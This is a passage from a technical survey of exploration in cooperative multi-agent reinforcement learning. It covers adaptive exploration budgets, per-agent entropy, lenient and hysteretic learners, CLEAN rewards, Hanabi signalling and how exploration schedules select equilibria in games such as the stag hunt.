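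Fixing the budgets at their low initial values suppressed exploration, and fixing them at a high value made the agents explore so much that coordination became unstable. Son and colleagues also tracked the low-budget version over time in two tasks. In transport, four agents have to push a package too heavy for one, and in wheel, four agents have to spin a rod at a set speed. A score of 0 corresponds to a random team and 1 to a fixed reference performance.

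| Million steps | Transport: adaptive budgets | Transport: initial budgets | Wheel: adaptive budgets | Wheel: initial budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 1.07 | 0.80 | 1.01 | 0.96 |

Adaptation made a large difference in transport, mainly by speeding up learning, but little difference in wheel. Some steps in transport seemed bad in the short run but promising over a longer horizon. After 6 million steps, agents with adaptive budgets learned from the bonus in 80% of these cases, compared with 21% for those with initial budgets. The method should produce this behaviour, because a detour around a teammate lowers reward at first and raises it later.

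The evidence that each agent needs its own budget is weaker. In a battle of five marines against six, the average budget rose from 0.94 to 2.58 between 1 and 20 million steps. The standard deviation between the agents' budgets was at most 7.4% of the mean at any of the three checkpoints, and at most 12.5% with ten marines. Nearly all the adaptation was over time rather than between agents, at least in these teams of identical units. Son and colleagues didn't test a single shared budget.

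How much the method gains over a fixed bonus weight depends on the task. In the five-marine battle, it scored 0.80 after 20 million steps and won 60% of battles, while fixed weights of 0.1 and 1.0 scored about 0.3. Five fixed weights between 0.01 and 1 averaged 0.99 in tag and 1.00 in wheel, matching the adaptive method. The adaptive method reached 0.8 only 4% sooner in tag and 14% sooner in wheel, and its added components make training take about 1.7 times as long. Most of these comparisons are based on five runs.

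### Adjusting entropy agent by agent

Bonuses can distort the task, so another option is to control how random each agent's policy is. *An Adaptive Entropy-Regularization Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Sung, 2023) does this with ADER, a method that learns a target entropy for each agent during training, based on how the team's expected return would change if that agent's policy became slightly more random.

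Methods with an entropy bonus usually learn one value that combines future rewards with future entropy, so the value can rise just because agents act more randomly. ADER learns separate values for the return and for entropy. It then decomposes the return across agents, much as QMIX does, and calculates the derivative of the return with respect to each agent's entropy. In a workshop version of the paper, Kim and Sung explain that separating the values addresses the instability caused by adjusting several agents' temperatures at once.

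For example, a scout might lose the team almost nothing by trying different paths, while a teammate who has to hold a door open ruins the attempt with one random move. The two derivatives would differ, so the scout could keep a higher target entropy. This signal is more useful to a designer than the steadiness of a bonus because it measures how much an agent's randomness hurts the team. It is also harder to obtain. Oh and colleagues point out that ADER needs a QMIX-style decomposition, which the actor-critic methods in their own tests don't have. The derivative is also estimated from a learned value function, which has been trained on little coordinated play early in training, when exploration matters most.

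*Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a simpler signal, the agent's current entropy. It divides the strength of the entropy bonus by that entropy, so the push towards randomness grows as the policy becomes more predictable. When an agent goes from choosing evenly between two actions to preferring one 99 to 1, its entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.056 and the push becomes about 12 times as strong. This protects against settling too early, but an agent that is predictable because it has solved the task gets the same push as one that has settled on the wrong action.

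A schedule can respond to change instead of progress. *Tracking Drift* (2026) raises or lowers the entropy bonus according to how much the environment is changing, for example in its friction or in the task's objective. In tests with 12 tasks and four kinds of change, this reduced the share of performance lost and sped up recovery after abrupt changes. With several learners, such a rule could keep pushing exploration up, because an agent that explores more in response to its teammates' changes gives them a reason to explore more too.

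### High returns from a poor equilibrium

By any of these signals, a stable but mediocre team can look successful. The climbing game shows how little a target return helps. Suppose the exploration rate depends on the return in greedy test episodes through the sigmoid above, with a floor of 0.05, a ceiling of 1 and κ = 2. After random play, both agents choose C, and this joint action pays 5.

| Target return | ε while the pair plays C and C | What happens next |
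|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07 | Both agents move to B, the return rises to 7 and ε falls to the floor |
| 9 | 1.00 | Both agents stay on C and the return stays at 5 |

With the low target, the schedule stops exploration once the return reaches 7, although the agents would get 11 if both played A. A designer who knows about the 11 might choose a target of 9 to prevent this, but then exploration stays near 1. The row player moves to B only when ε is below 0.12, so the agents don't even reach 7.

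Self-motivated exploration avoids part of the problem by raising an agent's individual exploration once its behaviour is predictable from what its teammates observe. The budget method doesn't stop exploring at a fixed return either, because its reference follows the team's recent performance. However, only episodes that beat the reference can raise a budget. If both agents are choosing B and one switches to A alone, the reward falls from 7 to −30, so trying A could raise a budget only if both agents switched at the same time.

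### Novelty that runs out where agents need to meet

A bonus based on visit counts shrinks as an agent revisits a place, even if the team still needs the agent to go there. *When Intrinsic Motivation Fails*, a 2025 workshop paper, examines this in grid worlds where two agents must operate switches and doors to reach a room together. They receive a reward only after completing all the steps in order within one episode.

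The bonus is 1/√N, where N counts visits over all of training. Suppose an agent has stood on the first switch once in each of 10,000 episodes. The bonus for the switch is now 0.01, while the bonus for a side corridor it has visited 100 times is 0.1. The agent therefore has an incentive to skip the switch, and then its partner can't get through the door to look for the second switch. Raising β doesn't help because it multiplies both bonuses by the same factor.

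The experiments compared a count-based bonus with a variant that gave the same bonus only on an agent's first visit to a place in each episode. They varied how many meeting points a task had and how often the map forced agents to backtrack. The count-based bonus worked well with one meeting point. With two, it worked nearly as well as the variant if the map required little backtracking, but it did considerably worse on two maps that required more. The variant kept performing well on all of these maps. These results are preliminary. Agents in all of these tests also received each other's novelty bonuses, so sharing novelty did not prevent the drop.

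The paper attributes the drop to bonuses running out, but the alternative bonus runs out too. On the first visit in the 10,000th episode, both versions give 0.01 for the switch. However, the alternative gives nothing for returning to a place within the same episode, so an agent that has used the first switch has more reason to move on to new ground. The advantage may therefore come from better guidance within an episode rather than from a longer-lasting bonus. A bonus of 1 for every first visit in an episode, with no reduction for visits in earlier episodes, would never run out, but it also would not fade as the team improves, so the designer would again need a schedule to reduce it.

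## Keeping exploration noise out of what is learned

A team that explores less disturbs its members' value estimates less, but it also tries fewer new joint actions. Several methods weaken this trade-off by changing what agents learn from exploration instead of how much they explore. Each also changes which exploration schedules work well.

### Labelling old experience

A replay memory mixes samples from different points of the exploration schedule. Suppose the column player's greedy action in the climbing game is A, and half of the row player's memory dates from when the column player explored at ε = 1 and half from when it explored at 0.05. The row player's expected payoff from A was −6.3 in the first period and 10.1 in the second. A network whose input doesn't indicate the period learns the average, 1.9, which is wrong for both periods.

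*Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) tested two remedies. One is importance sampling, in which the memory also records how likely the partners were to choose the actions they took. Training then multiplies each sample's error by the partners' current probability of choosing those actions, divided by the recorded probability.

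Suppose an agent has four partners with ten actions each, and it learns from a sample recorded when they all played at random. The exploration rate ε is now 0.02. A partner whose recorded action is now its greedy action contributes a factor of 0.982/0.1, or 9.8, and any other partner contributes 0.002/0.1, or 0.02. The sample's weight is the product of the four factors. It is about 9,300 if all four recorded actions are now greedy, which is true of one sample in 10,000, and practically zero if none is. As ε falls, fewer old samples have much effect on learning. Foerster and colleagues clipped and rescaled the weights to stabilize training, which makes the correction less exact.

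Their other remedy, a fingerprint, extends each agent's observation with the training iteration and the value of ε when the agents collected the sample. The network can then learn that A was worth −6.3 at ε = 1 and 10.1 at ε = 0.05.

The experiments used two StarCraft battles, three marines against three and five against five, and lowered ε from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500 of 2,500 episodes. Fingerprints greatly improved networks given only the current observation, while importance sampling helped them slightly. With recurrent networks, which also use earlier observations from the episode, neither method helped in the smaller battle, but fingerprints helped in the larger one. A recurrent network can often detect an old sample from the random-looking moves in its episode. QMIX's agents also use recurrent networks, so these 2017 results probably overstate how much fingerprints would help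 QMIX.

Fingerprints make it safer to combine a long decay with a large replay memory. But ε is useful as a label only while it changes, so under a constant schedule only the iteration number helps. Fingerprints also don't prevent relative overgeneralisation, because a network that receives ε as an input still learns to avoid A while the partner favours C.

### Forgiving a partner's mistakes

Optimistic learners give less weight to disappointing outcomes, because a partner's random move may have caused them. Let δ be the difference between a new target and the current estimate. A hysteretic learner, as Palmer and colleagues describe it, uses two learning rates, with β smaller than α:

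- Q ← Q + αδ if δ is positive
- Q ← Q + βδ otherwise

With β = α this is ordinary Q-learning, and with β = 0 the estimate never falls.

The effect on the climbing game is large. Under fully random play, an estimate settles where the upward and downward corrections balance. For A at β = 0.1α, this happens where 11 − Q = 0.1 × [(Q + 30) + Q], so both players rate A at 6.7 instead of −6.3. The row player rates C at 4.2 and the column player rates it at 5.4, so both prefer A. They also prefer A at any other β below α/7.

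Early random play teaches ordinary learners to avoid A, but optimistic learners need it because they receive the payoff of 11 only when their partner also plays A. If both agents were already playing C, with β = 0.1α, each would rate A highest only while the other explored at a rate above roughly 0.5. A hysteretic learner should therefore form its preferences while exploration is still high.

Optimism also makes agents overrate gambles. Palmer and colleagues used a version of the game in which the reward when both agents choose B is 14 or 0 with equal probability, so the average is still 7. Under random play, both agents now prefer A only if β/α is between about 0.07 and 0.14. Below that range, at least one agent prefers B, and above it, the column player again prefers C.

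Lenient learning tries to avoid this problem by making the optimism temporary. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) showed that it helps in both cooperative coevolution and reinforcement learning. In the version of Palmer and Bloembergen (2017), in *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, each state-action pair has its own temperature T, which falls as the agent visits the pair. The agent's leniency is

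l = 1 − exp(−K · T)

The learner always updates on results that are better than expected but ignores a worse-than-expected result with probability l. This temperature controls how readily it ignores such results, unlike the temperature of a softmax policy, which controls how randomly actions are chosen.

Suppose the row player estimates the value of A at 11, receives −30 and has a learning rate of 0.1. If it updates, its estimate falls by 4.1. The table uses the researchers' basic settings, K = 2 and a starting temperature of 1.

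| | Early, T = 1 | Late, T = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | 0.865 | 0.095 |
| Probability of making the update | 13.5% | 90.5% |
| Average change in the estimate | −0.55 | −3.7 |

Palmer and Bloembergen also use the temperature to set the exploration rate. In each state, ε is the actions' average temperature raised to the power ξ, so agents keep exploring where they have little experience. A lower ξ means more exploration at the same temperature.

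The decay of leniency has to match the decay of exploration, so that leniency lasts until partners have become fairly predictable. On average, a lenient learner behaves like a hysteretic one with β/α = exp(−K · T). With K = 2, T = 0.5 and a row player that favours A, setting ξ = 1 gives ε = 0.5, and the column player's estimates settle at 7.0 for A and 3.2 for C. Lowering ξ to 0.25 raises ε to 0.84 and changes the estimates to 2.7 and 4.3, so the column player abandons A. Raising K to 3 then makes the column player more forgiving, and it prefers A again, at 5.2 against 4.7.

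Palmer and Bloembergen tested this in a grid world where two agents carry an object to one of two drop zones. One zone gives a reward of 0.8. The other gives 1 60% of the time and 0.4 otherwise, for an average of 0.76. Over 40 runs per method, hysteretic learners with β = 0.7α learned to use the better zone in 42.5% of runs. Lenient learners did so in 75% with ordinary ε-greedy exploration, and in 97.5% with temperature-based exploration at K = 3 and ξ = 0.25. Slowing the decay of the maximum temperature raised this to 100%, which is one more successful run out of 40, and added an average of 1.7 million steps per run.

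The order in which temperatures fall also matters. Agents pass through the start of a task in every episode, so the temperatures there can drop before the agents have learned what happens later. Palmer and Bloembergen therefore lower the temperature fastest for the last steps of an episode. With their basic settings, after 100 completed episodes of the same moves, the temperature is about 0.37 for the final move and about 0.90 for a move 50 steps earlier.

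The evidence on how much tuning leniency needs is mixed. Wei and Luke found that their version for small problems, which stores values in tables, usually needed at most one parameter adjusted. It also ranked among the best methods more often than any other they compared. For deep networks, *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that both the decay and the moderation factor K must be chosen carefully, and proposes an alternative with fewer settings. When rewards are deterministic, leniency may not justify its added complexity. In a version of the carrying task with narrow passages, hysteretic learners with β = 0.5α did as well as lenient ones and needed 1.6 million steps per run instead of 2.1 million.

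### Discarding failed episodes

Neither method distinguishes an unlucky reward from a failure to coordinate. Palmer and colleagues address this with negative update intervals. In their firefighting game, an agent's plan is the piece of equipment it picks up. For each plan, the agent keeps a range of returns it treats as normal. The top is the highest return so far. The bottom starts there and moves down slowly, but only after episodes whose return is close to the top.

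An episode enters the replay memory only if its return is no lower than the bottom of the range and no more than one standard deviation below the mean of recent returns for that plan. A total of −1 after one agent picks an explosive and the other a fire extinguisher therefore never reaches the network, but ordinary variation in successful episodes eventually does. Each plan has its own memory of 100 episodes, so a plan the agent now rarely uses stays represented.

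In 30 runs per setting, these learners mostly found the best joint plan, even with random rewards and when the agents couldn't see each other's choices. Lenient learners struggled in the hardest of these settings. They became vulnerable to periods of miscoordination when their temperatures fell quickly, and still had not settled after 10,000 episodes when the temperatures fell slowly.

The method needs to know in advance which plans exist and which one each episode belongs to. The lowest reward for successful coordination must also exceed the penalty for failure. If a plan sometimes fails badly even when no agent makes a mistake, the agent discards those episodes and overrates the plan. Agents still need enough random play at the start to see each plan succeed at least once, but they no longer need a low exploration rate to protect their estimates from failures.

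### Holding every policy fixed for a while

Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, divide training into phases. Each agent follows a fixed base policy throughout a phase, except that it takes a uniformly random action with a small constant probability ρ. Each agent therefore faces a stationary environment during the phase and can learn accurate values with ordinary Q-learning.

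At the end of a phase, an agent keeps its base policy if the learned values rate it close enough to the best. Otherwise it switches to a near-best policy, but only with some probability. The researchers call this inertia. It prevents a common failure in which two agents that have to match each other's choices both switch every time and keep failing to match.

Arslan and Yüksel prove that the base policies reach an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired, provided ρ and the tolerance for near-best policies are small enough and the phases are long enough. The proof covers games in which the agents can reach an equilibrium from any joint policy by switching to best replies one agent at a time. This includes all finite games with a shared reward. Each agent must observe the full state, but it doesn't need to see the other agents' actions or even know that they exist.

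Exploration still biases the values slightly. In the proof, the error is at most a constant times the probability that at least one partner explores, so larger teams generally need a smaller ρ. In the climbing game, any ρ below 0.08 gives the correct best replies. If both agents start with randomly chosen base policies and switch with probability one half, they end with a payoff of 11 in a third of cases and 7 in the rest. That improves on ordinary averaging learners, which never reach 11 when they start with random play, but the outcome now depends on the initial policies.

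The main setting to choose is phase length, since ρ never has to decay. Arslan and Yüksel tested several lengths in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with two states, at ρ = 0.1. With two actions, this means an agent tries the action outside its base policy on 5% of steps.

| Steps per phase | Expected trials of the other action per phase | Share of the time at an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 26% |
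| 25 | 1.25 | 53% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 78% |
| 100 | 5 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 99% |

The equilibria counted here include one in which both agents always defect. The phases also get long in larger problems. Even in the climbing game, collecting 20 trials of one action outside the base policy takes about 6,000 steps at ρ = 0.01, and those steps produce only one policy update.

A follow-up, *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019), adds random changes of whole policies between phases. If these changes are rare enough, the agents spend nearly all their time on team-optimal policies in the long run. Exploration has two rates, one for actions within a phase and one for policies between phases.

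### Exploring in private

Exploration can shape policies so strongly that they only work while it continues. In *Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning*, Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues (2015) trained a team at ε = 0.1, froze the policies and then replaced some of the agents with random ones. The team performed best when about 10% of its members acted at random.

In this task, every agent picks a number, and the team's reward depends on the sum x:

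G(x) = x · exp(−(x − μ)²/σ²)

One of the tests had 1,000 agents choosing from 0 to 14, with μ = 200 and σ = 400. The best sum is 400, for a reward of 312. At ε = 0.1, about 100 agents choose at random, and their choices add up to about 700. The best the other 900 can do is choose 0, for a reward of about 147. If every agent learned to choose 0 and exploration then stopped, the sum and the reward would both fall to 0.

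HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *CLEANing the Reward*, remove this effect by moving exploration out of the environment. All agents execute their greedy actions. Each agent then privately picks an alternative action c and calculates

C = G(joint action with its own action replaced by c) − G(actual joint action)

The agent updates its value for c with this difference, so no agent sees another's exploratory move. HolmesParker and colleagues argue that lowering ε can't fully solve the problem, because agents still explore in the environment while it falls. With 1,000 agents, their CLEAN rewards performed five times as well as the next best method, but they were compared with other reward signals, not with a carefully tuned decay of ε.

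CLEAN protects good coordination from noise, but it requires a way to calculate the reward for joint actions that never happened. It also doesn't search for joint changes, because each agent considers only changes to its own action, with everyone else's held fixed. If a pair in the climbing game is on B and B, each agent's private test of A gives a reward difference of −30 − 7 = −37, however often it runs the test.

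Private exploration doesn't disturb the other agents, so its rate can stay high, but each test takes computing time. In *Feature Selection as a Multiagent Coordination Problem*, Malialis, Brooks and colleagues (2016) gave each of roughly 2,000 genes its own agent, which decides whether a cancer classifier may use that gene. The reward falls if the team selects more than a limit of 10, 30 or 50 genes. With ordinary exploration at ε = 0.1, random choices alone would switch on about 100 genes, so the team would exceed every limit even if all the greedy choices were "off". CLEAN was the only method of its kind in the comparison that learned to stay within a limit without first filtering the genes.

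Their algorithm decays ε only for the private actions. When the private action equals the greedy one, the difference is zero and needs no calculation. With 2,000 agents and two actions each, ε = 1 therefore requires about 1,000 extra reward calculations per episode, and ε = 0.1 requires about 100. Each calculation means training and testing the classifier several times, so the schedule now mainly controls how much computation is needed.

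Colby and colleagues replaced the exact calculation with an estimate that each agent learns of how the team's reward varies with its own action, using only the reward that the system broadcasts. In the task with 15 choices per agent, this achieved 94% of the performance of exact CLEAN rewards and clearly beat difference rewards, which compare the team's reward with what it would have been had the agent taken a default action. With ten choices, it achieved only 78% of the performance of difference rewards. The researchers conclude that exploration noise matters less with fewer choices, but a more specific reason may be that the 100 random agents, choosing from 0 to 9, contribute about 450, which happens to be close to the best sum of 400.

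The published algorithm updates the estimate only for the action an agent executes, which is always the greedy one. An action the agent has never executed keeps its initial estimate, so private exploration can't reveal anything new about it.

Exact CLEAN rewards have a different problem, which is that too many agents may change policy at once. If 20 of 100 agents each find a change that would help on its own, all 20 may switch together and make things worse. Colby and colleagues noticed this when the approximate version sometimes did better. The approximation slows these switches, much as inertia does in Arslan and Yüksel's method. In one task with 1,000 agents, exact rewards did slightly better at a learning rate of 0.005, but the approximation did better at 0.01. When exploration is private, the designer has to control how fast policies change instead.

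Kagan Tumer, a co-author of this work, returned to counterfactuals in 2026 with Aydeniz and colleagues. They designed a counterfactual bonus to guide exploration towards joint behaviour. The rovers still explore in the shared environment, so the bonus, unlike CLEAN, does not remove exploration noise.

### Showing partners the greedy action

In some tasks, actions also carry information. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and must cooperate to play cards in the right order, for up to 25 points. The rules limit the number and content of the hints they can give, so good teams develop conventions about what an action means. A random action looks like a deliberate one, which makes these conventions harder to learn.

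Even a modest exploration rate can make a rare signal unreliable. Suppose a player has 20 possible actions and always takes one of them in a situation that comes up 1% of the time, but otherwise takes it only when exploring at random. Without exploration, a partner who sees the action can be certain of the situation. With an exploration rate of ε = 0.01, the probability that the situation has come up is 95%. It falls to 65% at ε = 0.1 and 24% at ε = 0.4.

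*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) solves this by letting an agent's partners see its greedy action during training, as well as the action it executes, which may be random. After training, ε is 0, so the executed action is the greedy one and the partners need no extra input. The extra input adds very little overhead, but the method assumes centralized training and partners who can observe or infer one another's actions.

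In a small signalling game with a maximum score of 10, independent Q-learners averaged about 9.5, and adding the greedy action raised the average to 9.97. For Hanabi, Hu and Foerster compared the method with VDN, which adds up the agents' values, using 13 runs of each.

| Players | Average score, VDN | Average score, with greedy action shown | Perfect games, VDN | Perfect games, with greedy action shown |
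|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.83 | 23.87 | 45% | 48% |
| 3 | 23.71 | 23.69 | 41% | 41% |
| 4 | 23.03 | 23.27 | 24% | 29% |
| 5 | 21.18 | 22.06 | 2% | 7% |

The benefit was largest with five players and absent with three, and the researchers don't explain why. Scores for three to five players were still rising after 72 hours of training and billions of samples.

Showing a partner's greedy action clarifies what the partner meant, but a random play can still waste a card or lose the team one of its three lives, and the value estimates still include that loss. VDN, which the method also uses, removes part of this noise because it computes its learning targets as if all agents will act greedily from the next step on, whereas independent Q-learning does this only for the learner itself.

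Hu and Foerster also replaced the usual decay with constant exploration rates. They ran 80 groups of games in parallel, each with a fixed rate between 0.1 and 0.00000001 that all players in a game shared. Only 12 of the 80 groups explored at more than 1%, and the average rate was about 0.7%. The replay memory therefore always contained both exploratory and nearly greedy games. Earlier Hanabi learners had set the exploration rate to zero after a short initial phase to keep their actions informative.

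## How the schedule decides which equilibrium is reached

Many games have several Nash equilibria, which are joint policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. How much the agents explore while learning can determine which equilibrium they reach, even if they always know the exact current value of each action.

### Smooth Q-learning

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study this effect with smooth Q-learning, a continuous-time model of agents that learn action values and choose by softmax. The agents play the same game repeatedly, and the game has no states. Let x_i be the probability that an agent takes action i, and r_i the expected reward of that action against the others' current behaviour. Then

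(dx_i/dt) / x_i = β [ r_i − Σ x_j r_j ] − α [ ln x_i − Σ x_j ln x_j ]

The first term, exploitation, raises the probability of actions that earn a higher reward than the agent's current average. The second term, exploration, moves probability from actions the agent takes often to those it takes rarely. The constant β sets how strongly the agent responds to rewards, and α sets how fast it forgets them. Leonardos and Piliouras call the ratio δ = α/β the exploration rate, but it works as a softmax temperature, not as the ε of an ε-greedy agent.

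Learning comes to rest where the two terms cancel for every agent, which happens when

x_i = exp(r_i/δ) / Σ exp(r_j/δ)

Such a state is a quantal response equilibrium, in which every agent plays a softmax response to the others' actual behaviour. These states approach Nash equilibria as δ approaches zero, and uniformly random play as δ grows.

In this model, each agent uses the exact expected reward of every action, including actions it almost never takes, so exploration doesn't help agents discover anything. Exploration can affect the outcome only because one agent's randomness changes the others' rewards.

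Leonardos and Piliouras prove that smooth Q-learning converges to quantal response equilibria in every potential game. In such a game, whenever one agent gains by switching its own action, a single function, the potential, rises in proportion to that gain. Every game with a shared reward is a potential game, with the reward as the potential. At a fixed temperature δ, the agents' learning increases the potential plus δ times the sum of their policies' entropies. This combined function can have many local maxima when δ is low, but has only one, close to uniform play, when δ is high enough for entropy to dominate.

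They also prove that an agent's regret stays below a constant in any game. Regret is the reward an agent has lost compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight, where reward includes a bonus for entropy. However, low regret doesn't mean that the team does well. Two agents stuck in a poor equilibrium have almost no regret, because each is playing its best response to the other.

### The stag hunt

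In a stag hunt, two agents each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which one can catch alone. Leonardos and Piliouras use these payoffs:

| The agent's own choice | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 3 | 0 |
| Hare | 2 | 1.5 |

Both (stag, stag) and (hare, hare) are Nash equilibria. The first is payoff-dominant because it gives both players the highest payoff. The second is risk-dominant, meaning it is safer when the partner's choice is uncertain. Against a partner that chooses at random, hare has an expected payoff of 1.75, compared with 1.5 for stag.

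If the partner hunts stag with probability x, stag is worth 3x and hare is worth 1.5 + 0.5x. The difference is 2.5x − 1.5, so stag is better when x is above 0.6. If both agents have the same temperature, they also have the same x in equilibrium, and it satisfies

ln(x / (1 − x)) = (2.5x − 1.5) / δ

The equation has three solutions at low temperatures and one at high temperatures.

| δ | Cooperative equilibrium | Dividing point | Safe equilibrium |
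|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.649 | 0.001 |
| 0.30 | 0.948 | 0.704 | 0.007 |
| 0.35 | 0.883 | 0.766 | 0.015 |
| 0.40 | none | none | 0.027 |
| 1.00 | none | none | 0.347 |

The dividing point is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one. If both agents start with a probability above it, they move to the cooperative equilibrium, and if both start below it, they move to the safe one.

As δ rises, the cooperative equilibrium and the dividing point approach each other. They meet at x ≈ 0.824 when δ ≈ 0.363, the highest δ for which the equation has a solution with x above 0.6, and then disappear. Just above that temperature, the probability of hunting stag falls from 0.82 to about 0.02, and each agent's average payoff falls from 2.37 to 1.48. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) had already found, in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, that learning can change drastically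 at such critical exploration rates.

Lowering the temperature again doesn't reverse the fall. The agents follow the safe equilibrium down to x = 0, where each gets 1.5. To return to stag, they would have to cross the dividing point, which is always above 0.6, but the safe equilibrium is below 0.5 at every temperature. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that this gap exists for any pair of temperatures, even if the two agents explore by different amounts.

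Cooperation collapses surprisingly early. At the critical temperature, each agent still hunts stag 82% of the time, and stag is still clearly better, at 2.47 against 1.91 for hare. But a softmax agent explores more when the values of its actions get closer. If one agent becomes slightly more random, stag becomes less attractive to its partner, which then becomes more random too, and so on until cooperation is gone. ε-greedy agents avoid this feedback because their exploration rate doesn't depend on the values. A pair that already prefers stag can keep hunting it until the exploration rate reaches 0.8, when each agent chooses hare 40% of the time.

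### How the path of exploration matters

Leonardos and Piliouras compared two schedules. One starts with high exploration and lowers it linearly to zero. The other starts low, peaks around the middle of the run and then falls to zero. In the stag hunt, both schedules led to the hare equilibrium from every starting point.

Under the first schedule, the agents begin at a temperature where the cooperative equilibrium doesn't exist, so cooling takes them along the safe branch. Under the second, agents that start out hunting stag together lose the cooperative equilibrium at the peak temperature and don't recover it. Both runs end with no exploration, where (stag, stag) is a stable equilibrium, so the final temperature alone can't explain why the agents aren't playing it.

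The effect of exploration depends on how long it stays high as well as how high it goes. Suppose two agents are at the cooperative equilibrium for δ = 0.3, where x is 0.948, and the designer temporarily raises δ to 0.4. With β = 1 in the equation above, x takes about 23 units of time to fall below the dividing point of 0.704. If the designer returns δ to 0.3 before then, the agents go back to hunting stag. If δ is raised to 1 instead, x takes only about 2 units to fall that far. A short or mild burst of exploration can be harmless, even though holding the same δ for longer would destroy cooperation.

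One agent exploring alone can end cooperation, but it has to explore much more than if both agents explored. A partner with a temperature close to zero keeps hunting stag as long as the explorer does so more than 60% of the time. The explorer's rate falls to 60% at δ ≈ 2.47, almost seven times the critical temperature for two agents exploring together. Once the partner has switched to hare, the explorer also switches as its own temperature falls.

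The same mechanism can also move agents to a better equilibrium. In another of their games, each agent gets 1 if both choose the first action. If both choose the second, one gets 1.5 and the other gets 1.8. If their choices don't match, both get nothing. Here the better equilibrium is also the risk-dominant one. With either schedule, agents that started near the worse equilibrium ended up in the better one.

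When two agents have two actions each and share a reward, random play can't mislead both of them, and the better equilibrium is always the risk-dominant one. In the stag hunt, each agent also has two actions, but the rewards are not shared. An agent that hunts hare alone gets 2 while its partner gets 0.

### When the agents prefer different equilibria

In the battle of the sexes, two agents want to choose the same place but disagree about which. In Leonardos and Piliouras's version, agent 1 gets a payoff of 1.5 if they meet at the first place and 1 at the second. Agent 2 gets 1 at the first place and 2 at the second. If they go to different places, neither gets anything.

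Agent 1 used the low-high-zero schedule in two runs that differed only in agent 2's schedule. The agents reached one equilibrium when agent 2 also used the low-high-zero schedule, and the other when it used the high-to-zero schedule.

Because of the payoffs, the agents end up at the place preferred by whichever one reduces its exploration first. When its partner chooses at random, agent 1 does better at the first place (an expected payoff of 0.75 versus 0.5), and agent 2 does better at the second (1 versus 0.5). Suppose both are nearly random and agent 1 reduces its exploration first. It settles on the first place, which is better for it as long as agent 2 goes there more than 40% of the time. Agent 2 can then get 1 by going there too or nothing by going to the second place, so it also settles on the first place when it later reduces its exploration. If agent 2 reduces its exploration first,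 both end up at the second place.

If both agents cool slowly at the same rate, they end at the second place, because agent 2 has more at stake and becomes predictable sooner. At δ = 1, agent 2 already goes to the first place only 36% of the time, so agent 1 starts to prefer the second. In this game, giving both agents the same schedule therefore still affects which equilibrium they reach.

### A game with ten actions

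Leonardos and Piliouras also tested a potential game with two agents and ten actions each. They drew the potential at random, except that they set one joint action to the highest value, 10. They ran the game 100 times, starting the agents near a different joint action each time and using the low-high-zero schedule for both. At first, the agents settled on many different local optima across the runs. At the peak of exploration, they moved close to uniform play in every run. When exploration fell to zero, all 100 runs reached the best joint action.

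This success depended on how much the agents explored. When agent 2 explored less in the same game, all runs ended at a potential of 9.561, including those that had started close to the best joint action. In a second ten-action game, which gives a reward only when both agents choose the same action, strong exploration again led every run to the best value of 10. With weaker exploration, the runs ended at an average of 8.559. In each of these experiments, exploration removed the effect of the starting point, so every run ended at the same outcome, whether or not it was the best one. Agreement between runs from different starting points is therefore not evidence that the agents have found the best outcome.

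The first game is also easier than it looks, because in its published potential the two actions in the best joint action rank second and third out of ten against a random partner. Agents that start with random play and gradually explore less therefore already lean towards them. In the climbing game, the actions that lead to the payoff of 11 do very badly against a random partner, and Claus and Boutilier's softmax learners ended on the payoff of 7. A period of high exploration seems to help most when the actions in the best joint action also do well with an unreliable partner.

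### Unbounded gains and losses

Leonardos and Piliouras prove a general version of these examples. For any number M, however large, there is a game in which agents that explore too much end up with at most 1/M of the payoff they would have reached with little exploration, and another in which exploring more multiplies the final payoff by at least M. Both results hold for a region of starting points, and exploration by one agent can be enough to produce them.

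The proof constructs two games with two actions each. These are the payoffs for M = 50:

| Joint action | Agent's payoff, loss game | Agent's payoff, gain game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 100 | 100 |
| Agent chooses A, partner chooses B | 0 | 1.5 |
| Agent chooses B, partner chooses A | 99 | 99 |
| Both choose B | 2 | 2 |

In the loss game, agents that start near A and explore little get 100 each. If they explore past the critical temperature and then stop, they get 2 each. In the gain game, agents that start near B and explore little keep getting 2, but heavy exploration raises their payoff to 100. The games differ only in the payoff for choosing A alone, which makes A the risk-dominant action in the gain game.

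The theorem shows that such games exist, but not how common they are. The size of the effect also has little to do with learning. When its partner chooses A, an agent gains only 1 by choosing A rather than B. When its partner chooses B, it gains 2 by choosing B rather than A in the loss game, and 0.5 in the gain game. These differences don't depend on M, and smooth Q-learning responds only to them, so the agents follow exactly the same path for M = 1 and M = 1,000. The large numbers come from a payment that an agent gets whenever its partner chooses A, which its own choice barely affects. A designer can learn from the theorem that exploration may raise or lower a team's payoff, but not by how much in a particular task.

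### Learning rules that select a different equilibrium

The schedule alone doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024) compared two learning rules in a two-stage stag hunt in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent gets 3.75 if both choose stag at both stages, and 1 if they hunt hare together. They ran each rule 100 times for 10,000 updates, starting every run from uniformly random policies.

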